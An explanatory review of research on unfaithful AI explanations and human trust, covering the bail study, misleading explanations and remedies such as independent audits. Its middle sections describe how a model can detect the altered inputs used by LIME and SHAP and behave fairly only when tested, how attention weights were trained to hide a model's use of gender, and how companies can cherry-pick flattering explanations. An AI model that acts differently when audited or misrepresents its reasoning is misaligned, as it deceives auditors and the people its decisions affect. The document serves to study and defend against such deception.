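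People who see many explanations have more chances to notice a pattern. A loan officer may read 50 letters a week, while an applicant reads perhaps one in her life. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which tested when an AI assistant should show explanations, offers a hint of this effect. In one task, when people's trust was already low, showing explanations with every output made them more likely to underuse the assistant's advice. The researchers suspect that people stopped trusting the explanations because constant explanations exposed them to many misleading ones.

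This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing repeated use eroding trust, but the researchers offer it only as a suspicion. In the other two tasks, explanations helped people whose trust was low. The misleading explanations may also have been faithful to the model.

### Warning people in advance

If nasty surprises lower trust, a company might try to prevent them by describing the system's limits beforehand. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI system's predictions about 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma risk score, a reliability score and a heatmap.

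The researchers wanted to measure calibration, which is how closely people's trust matched the system's actual performance. They gave five groups different introductions to the system. One group saw no examples, while three others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that a small rotation, blur or change in brightness could greatly alter both the prediction and the heatmap for the same lesion.

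Only the warning about limits reliably affected calibration, and only when people rated individual cases, not when they answered a general questionnaire about trust in the system. Even for individual cases, the effect appeared with only some measures of the system's performance. On average, the particular photographs people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust in individual cases was from the system's performance, and the introductions added about 3%. People did not become better calibrated as they worked through the 15 cases.

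These results give little reason to think that a general warning would protect a company's reputation. But the warning Ventura and colleagues tested was about instability, not unfaithfulness, and it didn't tell people which cases to be careful with. The bank could be more specific and write, "If the same missed payment is in our records as well, clearing your credit file alone will not lower your score." This would correct the applicant's false expectation before she acts on it, so it would be useful to her whatever its effect on her trust.

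### Who gets the blame

The damage to trust depends on whether people blame the explanation, the model or the company. If they blame only the explanation, the bank can replace its letters and keep people's trust in the model, but if they blame all three, one bad letter could lead them to reject good predictions.

The available measures can hardly distinguish these cases. Papenmeier and colleagues used a questionnaire that covers the system's reliability and predictability, people's attitude towards its engineers, and their general tendency to trust, and averaged all of these into one number. Hunsicker and colleagues asked, "How much do you trust the algorithm?", and acknowledge that the answer could refer to the whole system or just to the latest score. Of the 17 studies with explanations in Sperrle and colleagues' review, only three asked whether people trusted the explanations themselves.

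Better questions might not be enough, because people may not distinguish between the things they are asked about. Ventura and colleagues asked separately how much people trusted a prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was, and the answers were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93). People may also fail to distinguish a faulty explanation from a faulty model. That would support Martens and colleagues' worry about misplaced distrust, but the participants in Ventura's study weren't reacting to explanations they knew to be unfaithful.

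### Finding out later

None of these experiments let people rely on explanations and then told them that the explanations had been unfaithful. Han and colleagues gave participants the faithfulness score from the start, and the other studies left participants to notice any unfaithfulness themselves. This research therefore hasn't tested the most direct form of the erosion argument, in which someone acts on a false explanation and later learns that it was false.

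In such an experiment, participants could use the loan model for 20 applications, with one group getting faithful letters and a second group getting letters that swap the weights. The researchers would then tell half of the second group about the swap, and ask everyone how much they trusted the letters, the model's predictions and the bank. Another 20 applications would show whether people who knew about the swap still followed the model when it was right. A third group could learn about a harmless fault, such as a misprinted date, to show whether people react to unfaithfulness or to any mistake.

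The participants in these experiments were mostly online volunteers and students, along with 22 doctors and some people with recruitment experience. Their reactions are poor evidence of how auditors, developers or whole organisations would behave. A developer who finds a false explanation may just replace the explanation software. An auditor might respond more severely. If the bank's letters had hidden the fact that the model used the bank's own payment records, the auditor would have good reason to recheck every earlier finding that relied on the letters, even if the model predicted defaults well.

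## When unfaithful explanations win trust

An unfaithful explanation that sounds reasonable may make people trust the model more if nobody discovers the fault. This trust is misplaced because they would withdraw it if they knew how the model worked. The auditor in the earlier loan example made this mistake when she passed a model whose explanation hid its use of the bank's own payment records. She will keep trusting the model unless someone tests it.

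To show misplaced trust, researchers have to measure how many people trust a model when shown the explanation and how many trust it when shown how the model really works. Lakkaraju and Bastani measured both in their bail study.

### The bail study

The researchers recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 said they knew the bail process in depth and 31 said they were somewhat familiar with it. They showed the students the 37 features in a set of bail records and asked which ones a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list to leave out, while earlier jail terms and missed court dates topped the list to use.

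The researchers then built the model described earlier, which went against both preferences. It classified 83% of new cases correctly. They wrote it as if-then rules so that people could read it. One rule labels an African American man who doesn't pay rent as risky.

Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, chosen at random, together with its fidelity. The researchers warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. They then asked a yes/no question: "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?"

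| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the features people wanted | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

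In their written reasons, the students mostly discussed whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. The explanation with all four features also misdescribes the model, which does not use jail terms or missed court dates, but it led people to much the same verdict as the model's own rules did. An explanation can therefore be partly unfaithful without causing misplaced trust, as long as it is right about the features its readers care about.

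Lakkaraju and Bastani don't give the size of each group, but 41 people in four groups is about ten each. The 9.1% is therefore probably one person in eleven, with a 95% confidence interval from almost 0% to 41%. If the 88% is eight people in nine, its interval is from 52% to almost 100%. The intervals don't overlap, so the main result is unlikely to be chance. The gap between 70% and 88% could be a difference of only one or two people, so it is weak evidence about whether adding the features people wanted made any difference.

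A single yes/no question also doesn't distinguish a student with serious reservations from an enthusiastic one. The answers record only what people said they would do, since nobody in the study made a bail decision with the model's help.

The study also included only one model, which deserved distrust, so the results can't show whether explanations helped anyone tell a good model from a bad one. The researchers deliberately created misleading explanations, so they showed that such explanations can mislead people but didn't measure how often ordinary software produces them.

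### Hiding a feature from the software

In the bail study, the researchers changed the explanation software to leave out race and gender. A dishonest company could instead change the model, so that an auditor who runs her own copy of LIME or SHAP gets a harmless-looking explanation.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how this can happen. Both methods question a model by giving it altered copies of an input, and those copies often look quite unlike real records. A model that can recognise them can behave well only when someone is testing it, like a car that cuts its emissions only on a test bench. In symbols, the combined model e is

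e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, otherwise ψ(x)

where f is a biased model and ψ is a harmless one.

Slack and colleagues tried this on records of 6,172 defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased model decided purely by race in the first two datasets and purely by gender in the third. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP didn't flag race or gender as important for any of the test cases.

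Many tests of faithfulness could miss the deception too, because they also run the model on altered inputs. Comparing real cases, as Dasgupta and colleagues do, should work better. For example, two real defendants might have the same value for the harmless feature but different races, and they would get different decisions. Researchers have since worked on repairing the explanation methods, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one defence.

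Developers can also manipulate attention weights, which don't depend on altered copies of the input. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender was a useful clue. During training they penalised the models for attending to words such as "she" and "Mr". In one network, the share of attention on those words fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A network of the same type given no gender words reached only 93.3%, so the manipulated one was almost certainly still using them.

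In some networks, information about gender passed into the hidden states of neighbouring words. In others, the numbers representing the gender words grew larger, which made up for their tiny weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected that Jain and Wallace's altered weights might never come from a real model, but these weights did. When Pruthi and colleagues showed people the manipulated weights, the people were misled into believing that a heavily biased model ignored gender.

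### Picking the most flattering explanation

A company may not need to tamper with anything, because different methods often give different explanations of the same decision and the company can choose among them. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou illustrate this in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* with one rejected applicant from an Australian credit dataset. They used ten algorithms to find what would have to change for the applicant to get credit. One changed only whether the applicant had a bank account. Another changed all fourteen features, including sex, and a third found no answer.

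A company can get the explanation it wants in several ways. It can switch to another method, or keep the method and change its settings. Some methods involve chance, so the company can run them repeatedly until it gets an explanation it likes. Some software even lets the user list which features an explanation may mention. If gender isn't on the list, no explanation will reveal discrimination by gender.

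In the loan model, a bank can easily hide its use of its own payment records by choosing an applicant with a missed payment in the credit file as the starting point for the SHAP calculation. The bank's records then get a SHAP value of 0, with no error in the arithmetic.

Hiding discrimination is the most studied motive, but Goethals and colleagues list others. A carmaker could choose the explanation of a crash that blames the driver. A recruiter could tell rejected applicants that they needed to know Python and show them an advertisement for a Python course. A lender could tell its preferred applicants to ask for a slightly smaller loan and tell the others to double their income.

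The explanations in these cases are technically correct, so "unfaithful" isn't quite the right word. In Nauta and colleagues' terms, they lack completeness. The effect on trust can be the same, though, because a rejected applicant sees one explanation and doesn't know that the company could have given a different one. Goethals and colleagues offer scenarios rather than evidence that companies do this, but companies have both the opportunity and a reason to do it.

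### Experiments with baseless and deceptive explanations

An explanation can be wrong about the model or about the world, and people often confuse the two. Three experiments with deceptive explanations differ in which of these errors they tested.

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing unfaithfulness. The researchers asked 80 people to judge whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, after reading its lyrics and hearing 20 seconds of it. Participants then saw the predictions of a supposed AI system and could change their answers. The researchers had invented the system and generated its predictions so that exactly half were right. For 40 participants, they added explanations that ChatGPT wrote around a line the researchers had picked at random from the lyrics.

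No model had made the predictions, so these explanations were completely unfaithful. They had little effect on behaviour. When the AI's answer differed from their own, people in both groups switched to it about 8% of the time. Seven people with explanations switched at least once, compared with ten without. On a trust questionnaire scored from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without, but only 31 people filled it in. None of the differences in trust or switching was statistically significant.

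The study is therefore inconclusive about whether baseless explanations win trust. The group with explanations also happened to be more accurate before seeing any predictions (70% against 63%), which gave it less reason to switch answers. Afroogh and colleagues cite a different study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

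Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, tested explanations that misled people about the world. Fifty people chose a route on a map that showed how long each route would take. An AI agent then recommended another route, usually a longer one, and they could change their choice. The researchers' example of such an agent was one that a shopkeeper pays for to send drivers past the shop.

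| Agent | What it told people | How often they changed their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | A long, true text on subjects such as topography and traffic signals | Over 43% |
| Contrastive | A comparison with slower routes only | Over 43% |
| Sociable | Flattery about the person's taste | 18% |
| Statistical | General formulas for travel time | 15% |
| Plain | A table of routes ranked by speed, with no explanation | 10.7% |

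Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their choice at least once. At the end, 40% said they would install the exhaustive agent in their car, and 38% said they would install the contrastive one. The plain agent also changed some minds, so flattery and formulas probably added little to the bare recommendation. The exhaustive and contrastive explanations clearly added to it, even though the exhaustive agent wrote nothing untrue.

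People falsely believed that the recommended route was better. The explanations also concealed the agent's real reason for recommending it, which is a kind of unfaithfulness, but Masters and colleagues don't report what people believed about how the agent chose the route.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports the largest of the three experiments, which concerned persuasive explanations for wrong answers. Each of 205 people saw 40 exam questions with an AI's answer and an explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The researchers chose every answer and told a language model to defend it, so the experiment varied whether the explanations were true but didn't test whether they were faithful.

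| Cases | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| People said they relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| People said they relied on what they already knew | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

Over all the questions, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher for trust than wrong ones. Fan and colleagues emphasise the top row, where trust was almost the same for both, but that row leaves out the cases in which people recognised a wrong answer from their own knowledge, so it overstates how gullible people were. The medical result is more worrying, because people trusted the wrong answers more. The most persuasive explanations tended to have a neutral tone and cite sources or statistics, much as an expert would.

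### Whether people can tell

People without access to the model can notice that an explanation is unfaithful only if there is a visible sign, such as a contradiction between two explanations or a stated reason that the model could not have used.

The Eurovision explanations contained clues of the latter kind. Some praised the singer's delivery, although the researchers had told participants that the AI received only the artist, the country and the lyrics. No participant mentioned this discrepancy. Of the 23 people who answered questions about the explanations, ten found them at least somewhat plausible and two called them implausible. Five thought the AI had too little information to predict well, and one noticed that different explanations contradicted each other.

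People may miss such clues because they don't read closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, researchers hid an instruction inside an explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers admit that they hid it too well. It was also in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's own answer, so people had little reason to read on.

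The same study suggests that reading an explanation is not enough to judge whether the AI is right. Participants predicted whether students would drop out of university, and could switch to the AI's prediction when it differed from theirs. Those with no experience of AI who saw text explanations switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the explanations convinced them without helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones. People with AI experience did somewhat better, switching in 51% of cases when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong.

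Experts can also miss a fault. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias. Experts who overlook a bias despite having an explanation are unlikely to notice one that the explanation hides, though the study doesn't show that these explanations were unfaithful.

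### Letting people question the model

One remedy is to let people ask questions instead of giving them a fixed explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried this with the six law students who hadn't taken part in the main experiment. They could use the explanation software to look up how the model treated defendants of different races or genders, and it displayed separate rules for each group. Only one of the six students trusted the model.

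That is encouraging, but there were only six people and, again, no fair model for comparison. An answer to a question about race has to mention race, even if the model treats everyone alike. The students in the main experiment rejected the model whenever race appeared, so some of the six may have been reacting to just the word. To find out, the researchers would have to let people question a fair model too and see whether they trusted it.

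People also have to think of the right question. The auditor of the loan model would need to ask specifically about the bank's own records. If a company has built its model to detect altered inputs, the model will give the harmless answers to questions about invented cases.

### Showing a score

A company could print a faithfulness score next to each explanation, but the score could itself mislead people. Participants in the bail study saw a fidelity score, and the explanation that misled the most people scored 98.2%, so the score may have made them more likely to be misled.

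A better measure would help only if people paid attention to it. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the experts largely ignored a low score when the highlights looked sensible. People may also take any number as a good sign. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people the system's accuracy increased their trust even when the stated accuracy was only 50%.

### Independent audits

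Goethals and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the model, the explanations and the decisions. They also want governments to agree on which explanation method companies should use in each situation. Until then, they would require companies to disclose their method and settings. Disclosure would make it harder for a company to switch methods between applicants, though it could still choose a flattering method once and keep it.

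Auditors need something to compare the company's explanations with. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) defines deception by comparison with a reference model, trained only to be accurate, and a reference explanation method that the reader trusts and understands. This comparison would expose a company that invents its explanations. But the suggested reference methods are LIME and SHAP, and Slack and colleagues fooled both in this same situation, where a regulator can run the model but can't look inside it. An auditor would do better with access to the model's code and to records of real decisions.

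Audits seem the most promising remedy for applicants, who can't run the tests themselves. Applicants would then have to trust the auditor, which is an improvement if the auditor is competent and has proper access. None of these proposals comes with an experiment showing how well it works.

### Prompts to check before accepting

Other remedies try to make people more careful. *Adjust for Trust* tested two of them with lay people answering science questions, and one of the two with doctors making diagnoses. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors over-relied on the AI when their trust was high, accepting 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

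When someone's trust rose above 8, the AI gave reasons why its own answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% in high-trust cases. The reasons helped less when the AI gave them every time, perhaps because people stopped reading them. In the science task, making people wait ten seconds before deciding also helped.

Both measures deal with wrong answers and probably wouldn't work against unfaithful explanations. A doctor who pauses over a diagnosis can use her medical knowledge to find the mistake, but pausing gives her nothing new to check an unfaithful explanation against. The method also depends on people reporting their trust after every problem, because the researchers couldn't infer it accurately from behaviour.

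Fan and colleagues propose having software check every number and citation in an explanation and label those it can't verify. They haven't tested this, and it too would catch only false statements about the world. A letter attributing a denial to a missed payment would pass because the missed payment is in the credit file, even if the model based the denial on something else.

Prompting people to test the explanation would be more useful. Before accepting that letter, a loan officer could clear the credit file in a copy of the application and run the model again. The score would not change, so she would know the letter is wrong. None of these experiments included such a prompt.

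In the bail study, trust was lowest among the people who read the model's own rules. Goethals and colleagues argue for using readable models more often where the stakes are high. Readable models would protect people from misleading explanations of bail or loan decisions, but they aren't yet an option for a chatbot with trillions of parameters.
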